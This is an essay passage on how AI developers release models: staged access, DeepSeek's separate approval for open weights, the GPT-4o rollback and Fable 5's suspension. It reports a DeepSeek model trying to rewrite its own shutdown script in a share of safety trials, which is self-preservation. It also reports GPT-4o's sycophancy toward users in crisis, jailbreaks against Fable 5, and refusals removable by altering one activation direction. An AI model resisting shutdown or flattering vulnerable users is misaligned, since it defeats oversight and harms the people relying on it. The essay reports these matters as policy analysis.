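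In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper wanted politicians to take responsibility for their mistakes and learn from them instead of hiding them or blaming others, so his reformer does not have the immunity that scientists enjoy. A developer who follows Popper therefore cannot excuse a harmful release by calling it an experiment. For Popper, whether a release counts as piecemeal would depend on how much it changes society, not on how much the software changes. A modest improvement to a model that millions of people use could change society a good deal.

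In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the Yale social scientist Charles Lindblom defended making policy in small steps, which he said competent officials already did. He argued that nobody can follow the textbook method of ranking their values, listing every option and tracing all the consequences when a problem is complicated. Officials instead compare a few policies that differ slightly from the existing one, choose one that people can agree on, and expect to return to the question soon. Because each step resembles the previous one, experience is a fair guide to its effects. Officials can also check the last forecast before making the next, and can often repair an error fairly quickly.

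Lindblom knew that officials working this way would overlook important consequences. He relied on other people to notice them, since in a democracy most interests have an agency or pressure group to watch over them. This safeguard is weaker when a developer adopts his method. Paying customers can complain or leave, but people whom a customer defrauds with the model may not know that a model was involved.

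David Collingridge was less confident that mistakes stay easy to correct. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what others now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change has become slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

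Collingridge advised people to assume they would be wrong and to prefer decisions they could correct, rather than try harder to forecast. A good decision under ignorance is one whose errors come to light quickly, do limited damage, and are easy to correct. Decision-makers should therefore keep alternatives available and continue looking for evidence that they chose badly. This supports releasing a model only if the developer can still change it and its errors would not take ten years to appear. It also implies that developers should worry when customers come to depend on a model, even though developers usually want that dependence.

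In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky opposed a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new without first guaranteeing that it will do no harm. He thought the rule would make people less safe, because nobody can give such a guarantee without experience, and the rule prevents people from getting that experience. Safety and danger also come from the same things. A vaccine, for example, may injure a few of the people who receive it while protecting the rest, so a regulator who looks only at the injuries will block it and leave everyone exposed to the disease.

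Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, the ability to cope with and recover from dangers once they appear. He preferred anticipation when people can both predict a danger reliably and know an effective remedy. Otherwise, they are likely to spend their resources guarding against the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in a small way when it capped the length of GPT-3's answers. They do better to build up general resources such as wealth and knowledge, which help against dangers that nobody predicted.

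By this test, a developer should anticipate some misuse. It can predict that someone will ask a capable model for help with a known pathogen, and refusals and filters are at least partial remedies, so it doesn't need to wait for the first attack before acting. Wildavsky's conditions give less guidance about a catastrophe that nobody can predict well, because a society might not survive to recover from it. He defended trial and error as a way for people to accept many small dangers to avoid large ones, with many independent people running the trials. Releasing one model on which thousands of businesses then build is closer to a single large trial.

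### The claim that wicked problems must be solved iteratively

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and co-authors mostly from Google DeepMind, uses Rittel and Webber's idea of wicked problems to support learning from deployment. In a passage that PromptRiskDB's *Institutional responsibilities* reproduces, the paper calls the beneficial deployment of AI assistants a wicked problem, which it defines as one whose solutions nobody can foresee and which people must solve "iteratively using feedback from data gathered as solutions are invented and deployed".

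The first half of the definition is roughly right, but the second half nearly reverses the 1973 paper. In the heading of proposition 5, Rittel and Webber write that there is no opportunity to learn by trial and error. Earlier, they describe the planning system that many of their contemporaries considered ideal, which would monitor the public and feed information back to decision-makers so that they could correct errors. They call it "unattainable" and doubt that it would even be desirable.

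Some of Rittel and Webber's remarks may have encouraged the other reading. They say that social problems are never solved, and at best are "re-solved" over and over. They mean that a dispute keeps returning for political judgment, and they give no reason to expect the answers to improve each time. They also want planning to be a process of argument, in which a picture of the problem and its solution "emerges gradually among the participants". This process is iterative, but the participants revise their understanding through criticism, and they can do much of this revision before they build anything. A developer could follow this advice by letting outsiders argue against a release while it is still only a proposal.

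Rittel and Webber also allow for trying things. Under proposition 6, they imagine a planner and clients considering an unusual idea and deciding, "OK let's try that". The decision depends on trust between them, and it's hard to see how a company could claim that trust from people who have never heard of its model.

Gabriel and his co-authors are wrong about what Rittel and Webber believed, but their advice could still be good. If a company is going to release an assistant anyway, it should measure the effects. They also ask for more than OpenAI does. They want people to be sceptical of any safety claim made before deployment, and they want continuous monitoring, with particular attention to the people most affected, including those who don't use the assistant. They cite Collingridge as a reason to be careful about trial and error, because bad features could become embedded in society. And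 they suggest that regulators may need the power to compel a rollback, so that the company that made a mistake isn't the only one that can decide to correct it.

They also think deployment is less necessary because laboratory testing "may largely resolve the alignment problem", and only the wider effects on society are too complex to reproduce in small experiments. In 2026, OpenAI staff found misaligned behaviour in ordinary use that the company's evaluations had missed, which counts against the claim about laboratory testing.

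### Small steps and computerised offices

Rittel and Webber object to incrementalism under proposition 8, which holds that every wicked problem can be considered a symptom of another problem. Someone who proceeds by small steps is likely to treat the symptom, and success can entrench the larger problem. In their example, computerising an office gives new power to the people who control the information, which may deter later attempts to change their roles. Rittel and Webber also observe that members of an organisation tend to see its problems on a level below their own, so a police chief asked what is wrong with the police will probably request better hardware.

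An AI developer could easily be like the police chief. Its logs contain requests and answers, so it will tend to correct those. OpenAI's 2022 statement contains a good example, although the company was making a different point. OpenAI was pleased that customers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and took this as evidence that safety and usefulness often go together. It conceded that what is good for a user may be bad for society, as when fully automated copywriting helps the people who publish the text but harms "the information ecosystem as a whole". A model that follows instructions better is a successful small step, but it also makes automated copywriting cheaper, and businesses that have come to rely on such copywriting will resist later restrictions.

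Lindblom later argued in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979) that a rapid series of small steps can transform a policy faster than a major reform that comes once in a generation, partly because small steps provoke less opposition. An incrementalist can also point out that Rittel and Webber offer nothing clearly better. They recommend tackling a problem at as high a level as possible, but admit that problems have no natural level and that higher-level ones are harder to do anything about. A planner who aims high is just as ignorant of the consequences, and will make larger mistakes.

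The argument for small steps works well against replacing them with a grand plan. It works less well against asking a developer to wait, and it does not address entrenchment, since a rapid series of small steps can make people dependent before anyone has decided that they should be. Collingridge's better answer is to judge each step partly by how much harder it makes the next change of direction. A developer might, for example, make it easy for customers to move to another company's model. That would hurt the developer commercially, and its logs would not show a need for it.

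### Whether "wicked" is a useful category

Several scholars doubt that planning problems form a distinct class, which both sides have so far assumed. John Alford and Brian Head, in *Wicked and Less Wicked Problems* (2017), complain that people use the word "wicked" too freely and treat wickedness as all or nothing. They propose degrees of wickedness along two dimensions: how clear the problem and its solution are, and how far the people involved differ in knowledge, interests and power. Many problems fall between the tame and the very wicked, and these mixed cases call for different methods.

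Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe go further in *Problematizing 'Wickedness'* (2019). They argue that Rittel and Webber contrasted planning with an idealised picture of natural science, in which problems are well defined from the start and scientists agree on what would solve them. In practice, scientists also argue about what their problems are. Turnbull and Hoppe would drop the "wicked" category and ask how well structured any given policy problem is, which depends largely on how far apart the participants are politically.

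In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) ask whether their hard problems, which include aligning AI systems with human goals and deploying them responsibly, are wicked in the sense of being unsolvable. They conclude that there is hope for partial solutions to "suitably sharpened versions" of the problems. For example, a developer can find out whether a model helps a novice grow a particular virus, even though it cannot settle whether the model will be good for the world. Rittel and Webber would warn that a developer may answer the sharpened question and then act as if it had answered the original one.

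Alford and Head's two dimensions do not include reversibility, so a release can count as very wicked on both without being a one-shot operation. For example, people disagree bitterly about how a chatbot should discuss abortion, and no answer will satisfy all of them, yet the host can change the chatbot's policy overnight. A problem's wickedness also does not show that a developer should learn by deploying, although Gabriel and his co-authors infer that it does. Whether a developer should do so depends on whether the release meets Collingridge's conditions for a good decision under ignorance.

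## The case for releasing in stages and judging open weights separately

A hosted model can come close to meeting Collingridge's conditions if its errors show up soon and customers have not become too dependent on it. Published weights fail at least one of the conditions, because the developer cannot correct other people's copies. Some developers therefore start with forms of access they can withdraw, use what they learn to decide whether to widen access, and demand better evidence before publishing the weights.

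Supporters of this view agree with OpenAI that developers learn things from real users that they could not have found out alone. They also agree with Rittel and Webber that anyone taking an irreversible step needs to justify it beforehand. They don't have to decide whether AI release as a whole is a wicked problem, only which step is irreversible.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations cheaply, so at first it published only a version with 124 million parameters. It published a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November.

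*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did in those nine months. Staff watched public forums for signs of misuse. Most of the people they found discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning, and the talk had died down by May. OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell asked readers to rate the credibility of the model's news stories, and the readers gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but thought that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

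OpenAI staged the 2019 release of GPT-2 by model size, whereas developers now usually keep the same model and widen access to it. Each stage was an open-weight release that OpenAI could not take back, so it could only choose whether to publish the next size up. The smaller versions were a useful trial only to the extent that they resembled the larger ones.

The Cornell scores made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model, because readers found it only slightly more convincing than the 774-million-parameter version. But OpenAI had released that version itself, so each release made the next look less risky. In August, two computer scientists at Brown University added to the pressure by publishing their own reconstruction of the full model, which left OpenAI with little to gain by withholding the original.

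In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The GPT-2 release shows that a company can release a model in stages and learn from doing so, but not that OpenAI would have stopped if it had found such evidence.

### From chosen partners to open weights

Thinking Machines proposed a fuller version of the idea in 2026. The company argues that the safety of publishing weights depends on both the model and the "ecosystem" around it, meaning the people and organisations who will have to defend themselves against misuse. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might therefore become acceptable next year without being changed. The stages are meant to give defenders the time and tools that would make it acceptable.

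At first, only a limited group can send requests to the model. They look for and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and work out how an attacker might use the same model. Thinking Machines compares this to responsible disclosure in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair before telling the public. Anthropic's Project Glasswing took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving it first to people who could fix the flaws it found.

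The head start helps only if the partners finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable model, possibly from another company. Thinking Machines concedes that the stages have to move quickly for this reason. OpenAI also began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, so the developer does not always decide alone how wide the first stage should be.

Trusted partners can discover what a model is able to do, but they are a poor guide to what strangers will do with it. To learn that, the developer needs the next stage, in which it monitors the public's use of the model. Thinking Machines hopes this stage will show the patterns of misuse that might appear "once controls come off". But people who know a company is watching may behave themselves, as Bob does in Yudkowsky and Soares's mock town, or go elsewhere. A sensible fraudster would wait for the weights. The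 developer will therefore see careless misuse and some determined attempts, but will have to guess at the rest.

Hosted fine-tuning comes between ordinary hosted access and open weights. It lets the developer and outsiders see how the model behaves once people modify it. Defenders can also use it to build tools. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned its open gpt-oss models into classifiers that check text against a written safety policy. Thinking Machines would also give vetted safety researchers "white-box" access, letting them examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. It compares this to crash-testing a car.

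Under the Thinking Machines proposal, a developer releases open weights last, if at all. The company admits that the proposal is a framework and not yet a standard. It has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how much uncertainty to tolerate, what change in a model should halt the process, or how to measure whether the ecosystem is ready. These are the hardest parts of the proposal, and until they are settled, two companies could follow the same stages and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Thinking Machines promises a more detailed framework that will include conditions for stopping.

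Inkling did little to test staged release, since the company released the weights together with the hosted fine-tuning. It had concluded from tests that the model added little to the risk from existing open models. That may well have been right for a model behind the frontier. The stages are meant for stronger models, and the company says its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier.

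### DeepSeek's separate test for weights

The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which built its reputation on open weights, went further in addressing when to withhold them. On 3 December 2026 it posted a twelve-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but now requires separate approval for hosted services and downloadable weights, so a model approved for use on its website is not automatically approved for download.

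The document soon disappeared from DeepSeek's website. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网, noted on 4 December that it was gone and relied on copies other people had saved. It is unclear whether DeepSeek has withdrawn the policy or only taken down the page.

Before any release, DeepSeek assesses a model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. In each area, according to the Beijing journalist 赵 (2026) in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, its testers must determine what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

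The last question is the reason for judging the two channels separately. A hosted model has filters that a downloaded one lacks, so testers have to repeat the tests on any open-weight candidate with the filters off. A company that tests only the hosted version can badly underestimate how often the downloaded one misbehaves. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a safety organisation, to assess one of its models, and Concordia published the results in late November. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 per cent of trials with the filters on and 40 per cent with them off.

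Turning off the filters leaves the trained refusals in place, but someone who downloads the model can remove those too. OpenAI and Thinking Machines therefore also tested versions of their models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The same problem affects the question about tendencies. DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive and one that is also inclined to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). That distinction is sensible for a hosted model, but someone who downloads a model can give it new inclinations.

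DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading models that other companies offer only as a hosted service.

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis, safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
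| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each area and ignores overall rankings, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out. A model with mediocre general scores could therefore be rated L3 for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek would have to keep its weights private unless it could show the margin.

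A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek has decided not to reach. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework has five red lines across the four areas, and each depends on where the model will run, who might misuse it, and which of its abilities would help them. The safety margin is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek applies its safeguards.

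Such a margin makes particular sense for a step nobody can reverse. A host that slightly underestimates the danger of its service can tighten the filters when it notices, but a company that publishes weights cannot recall them, so it needs to allow for error in its estimate before release. DeepSeek has not said how large the margin should be.

For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will prefer safeguards that still work after release. That is the right priority for open weights, though it rules out most of the safeguards a host would normally rely on. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability. Alibaba and Tencent had recently chosen something like the last option, announcing that they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

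The tiers depend on a baseline that shifts as other companies release models, and the red lines only partly fix this. Petropoulos and colleagues raised the same objection to OpenAI's comparison with existing open models. Suppose a careless company publishes a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. DeepSeek's next model, if slightly worse at the same task, would then be L1 and need only the standard assessment. DeepSeek seems to have noticed the problem. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, its assessors must record both how much a release adds to existing risk and how much it contributes to the cumulative total. A long series of small additions would raise the second figure, but that figure does not determine the tier.

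### Harms that nobody can undo

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, also uses irreversibility as a criterion, but applies it to the harm instead of the release. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI gives a risk its closest attention only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it at once or that no feasible remedy would exist. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

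In Rittel and Webber's examples, a freeway is hard to remove once built, while a school curriculum can be changed but has lasting effects on the pupils who were taught it. DeepSeek's separate approval for weights guards against releasing something that nobody can remove, and OpenAI's criterion guards against lasting effects. A developer needs to consider both, because permanent copies of a harmless model are nothing to worry about, whereas a hosted model that helped someone start an epidemic would have done its damage before anyone switched it off.

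OpenAI's condition excludes harms that build up slowly and that people can repair along the way. That exclusion is reasonable if somebody is watching for these harms and can act on them. But OpenAI also requires a harm to be measurable, and some slow harms may be impossible to repair because nobody measured them in time.

In the same version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would deal with it by other means, such as restricting political campaigning and investigating influence operations. A company that hosts its model can do this, but nobody can close the account of a person who runs a downloaded copy. DeepSeek therefore has more reason to keep manipulation among the risks it checks before release.

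### Whether the stages can end in refusal

Critics can say that a staged release is just a slow release. The developer announces the first stage, customers and researchers ask for the next, competitors catch up, and the company eventually publishes everything. GPT-2's release followed this pattern. By November 2019 OpenAI had some unwelcome findings about credibility, extremist use and its own detector, and it published the weights anyway. The decision looks defensible in hindsight, but it is hard to say what finding would have led OpenAI to withhold them.

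Thinking Machines anticipates the objection and says that its stages are "not a fixed sequence". Yet it describes them as a path towards openness and tells developers to choose the most open option the evidence supports. A developer following that rule will keep looking for evidence that justifies a more open release. The company replies, fairly, that holding a model back also does damage. It believes that without strong open models, a few laboratories would end up with most of the expertise in training AI, and everyone else would be less able to understand or govern it.

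A developer could answer the critics better by writing down, before a stage begins, which results would end it. DeepSeek's L3 tier is a partial example, because the weights stay private unless somebody makes the case for publishing them. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can withhold a model it has already built, although that was a single decision about a hosted product. There is no record yet of a developer taking a strong model through several stages and then deciding from the evidence not to publish its weights.

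### Who decides, and who gets access

In both proposals, the developer judges its own model. DeepSeek keeps the teams that test models organisationally separate from those that manage releases, which should help. But its ethics committee has at least seven members, all from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites outside experts only when it thinks they are necessary. Some of the people voting on a release may therefore have helped build the product.

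ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. DeepSeek will include a statement in the model card (the document published with a model) naming the risks it assessed and explaining its decision to release. Outsiders could learn from this that DeepSeek found a margin, but not necessarily whether it was wide. 刘 doubts that companies in such a competitive industry will strictly enforce their own promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

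Outside testers help, but testing a model does not give them the power to decide what happens to it. Thinking Machines had four organisations examine Inkling and then made the decision itself. This matters more for open weights than for a hosted service, because the power to compel a rollback, which Gabriel and his co-authors suggested for regulators, would be nearly useless once a company had published the weights. An outside check on open weights therefore has to come before the release.

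Limited access also helps some defenders more than others. If a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in a popular browser, everyone who updates the browser benefits. A small company with a flaw in its own payroll software gets no such help, and will face the same attackers once similar models spread. A developer choosing which organisations get access will also find it easier to trust a large firm with a security department than a volunteer who maintains a useful program in the evenings. Early access may give large firms a commercial advantage as well as a safer network.

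Keeping the strongest weights private has a similar effect. A law firm that is not allowed to send its clients' files to another company's servers can run a downloaded model on its own machines, but it cannot use a hosted one. Under DeepSeek's policy, such users might have to use older or less capable models. That loss would be worth accepting if it prevented a serious risk of catastrophe, but it would still fall on people who did nothing to create the risk.

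Safety research depends on access too. Thinking Machines credits researchers who could study open weights directly with discovering how shallow a model's refusals are. For example, they found that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer and can be removed by altering a single direction in the model's internal activity. Developers could let vetted researchers do the same work on unpublished models, but they would have to admit people who are likely to embarrass them, and they may choose less critical researchers instead.

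## What withdrawing a hosted model undoes and what it leaves

The case for releasing in stages depends on the developer being able to take back the early stages. If hosted access is hard to withdraw, starting with it protects people less than it seems to, and Rittel and Webber's argument applies well beyond open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have each withdrawn a widely available model at short notice, OpenAI because an update had gone wrong and Anthropic because of a US government order.

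### What a rollback changes

When someone sends a message to a hosted model, the host's software adds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and passes both to servers running the model's weights. To roll the model back, the developer loads an earlier set of weights and sends requests there instead, so the earlier version writes all new answers. The faulty weights still exist, but outsiders cannot use them unless somebody steals them.

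The developer can also rewrite the system prompt without changing the weights. This is faster but works less well against habits the model learned in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cites Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive. He suggested that once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, or prone to flatter users and agree with them, the behaviour is part of the weights and nobody can simply switch it off.

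Neither method changes anything the model has already written or done. Users keep its answers. Some answers also stay in the service, so when a user returns to an old conversation, the restored model reads the faulty replies as part of the text it has to continue. A rollback also does not undo what a model did as an agent. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI model publicly posted a research result that competitors then used.

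### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One rewarded the model during training for the kind of answer users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from the company's standard tests and from a trial with a small number of users still looked good. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that people in the trial preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it each day.

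Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried the update and told colleagues that it felt off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the approval of users in the trial, and it launched the update. The trial was a poor guide to sycophancy because the users scoring the model were the ones it was flattering.

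Once everyone had the update, complaints came quickly. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying examples. In one, a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

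By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. Free users got the older version first, and paying users got it on Tuesday. About five days passed between the first user receiving the update and the last one losing it, and OpenAI spent most of that time noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

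The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March, and that Altman described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company wanted to keep. A rollback can only restore a version the developer already has, including its faults. OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o as the default until 7 August, when it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions.

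The fault in the April update was also easy to spot, since anyone could see the flattery on their own screen. OpenAI's leaders had been receiving puzzling emails since March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not attribute these cases to the April update alone, and some of the harm came from versions that OpenAI had no plans to withdraw.

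### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to the trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. When a classifier detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

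Before the launch, Anthropic, the US and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards. This included a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for flaws they find. In more than 1,000 hours, the bounty produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief testing period. Anthropic said at launch that probably no developer could make a model proof against every jailbreak.

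At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order under US export controls to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

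Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the reason. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models could find the vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration.

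Anthropic complied with the order but objected to the standard behind it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow jailbreak is no reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard, applied to every company, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

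The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the Amazon finding was minor, even though it comes from the company whose product was offline. But anyone who defends hosted release by pointing out that a developer can withdraw the model should expect some withdrawals to look unnecessary afterwards. On the first evening, officials may not be able to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one, and they can reverse a pause if it turns out to be a mistake. Anthropic has a stronger argument about the general standard. If any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, every hosted model qualifies, and the government would need some other reason for choosing which ones to recall.

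The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the suspension. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily someone could find it.

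### Exploits, records and copied abilities

The demonstration code that the Amazon researchers obtained would have worked just as well after Anthropic switched Fable 5 off. This hardly mattered because the researchers had no wish to attack anyone and other models could write the same code. But a criminal who had obtained something more dangerous during those three days could have kept it and used it in August. Fixing the problem would then have depended on the software's maker repairing the flaw and its customers installing the repair, and Anthropic controls neither step.

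A host can at least use its records to look for the damage. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks, including ones spread across many requests. It could search that traffic for other people who had used a newly discovered jailbreak, and warn the makers of any software they had probed. People do not learn from a model's withdrawal that an answer they relied on was bad, but OpenAI could have used its records to contact those who had received alarming advice from the April update. Georgetown Law lists as an open question how the company informed those users.

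Distillation copies a model's abilities as well as its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies concentrated on Claude's strongest skills, such as coding and using software tools.

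Closing accounts did not stop the companies for long. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so they went through resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company moving that fast would have had about two days with Fable 5 before the suspension, although Fable 5's distillation classifier should have made distillation harder.

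These figures measure how much the companies asked Claude, but not how much their models learned from its answers. Anthropic also has reasons to stress the threat, because it competes with these companies and wants stricter controls on chip exports to China. Even so, withdrawing Claude would not delete the answers other companies have already saved, or remove the abilities their models gained by training on them.

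Anthropic says such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A company collecting coding answers has no need to collect refusals, and the classifiers run on Anthropic's servers, so the copier does not receive them. The copier can add its own safeguards, but Anthropic cannot require it to. If the copier then publishes its weights, anyone can download abilities that began in a hosted model.

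### When users want the model back

Rittel and Webber warn that every attempt to reverse a decision or correct its consequences "poses another set of wicked problems", which are subject to the same dilemmas. The April rollback gives this little support, because users had demanded it and few can have come to depend on an update that lasted less than a week.

The removal of GPT-4o itself fits the warning much better. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it took GPT-4o away from most ChatGPT users, for whom it had been the default model for 451 days. Users protested so strongly that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

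Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from that month. About 13 per cent described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks. One person who used it as a creative partner called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". About 27 per cent expressed a personal attachment, often describing GPT-4o as a friend. Lai also found that complaints about losing the choice of model tended to go with talk of users' rights, although data of this kind cannot show that one caused the other.

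*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is a larger study that covers the movement up to March 2026, using 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship with it, and 28 per cent objected that nothing else was equivalent. Only about 2 per cent of the intelligible posts were mainly about finding an alternative. Both studies sampled people who used a protest hashtag, so they are better evidence of what the protesters wanted than of how many ChatGPT users agreed with them.

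These users missed some of the qualities that had made GPT-4o risky for others. A warm, validating chatbot may comfort a lonely person but also encourage someone's delusions. Stanford psychiatrists who compared the two models found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but many of the protesters found it cold. This left OpenAI with a wicked problem in Rittel and Webber's sense, because people who want different things from a chatbot will disagree about whether the correction improved it.

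The correction also created pressure to undo it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. Altman announced that month that ChatGPT could be friendlier again because OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

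*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers users' attachment itself a safety concern, because a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Customers resisted GPT-4o's retirement and succeeded for a time, whereas Doker worried that an AGI itself might resist being switched off.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day and that newer models offered more warmth and more control over style. On a service of ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that some users, panicked about losing GPT-4o, were building their own versions of it.

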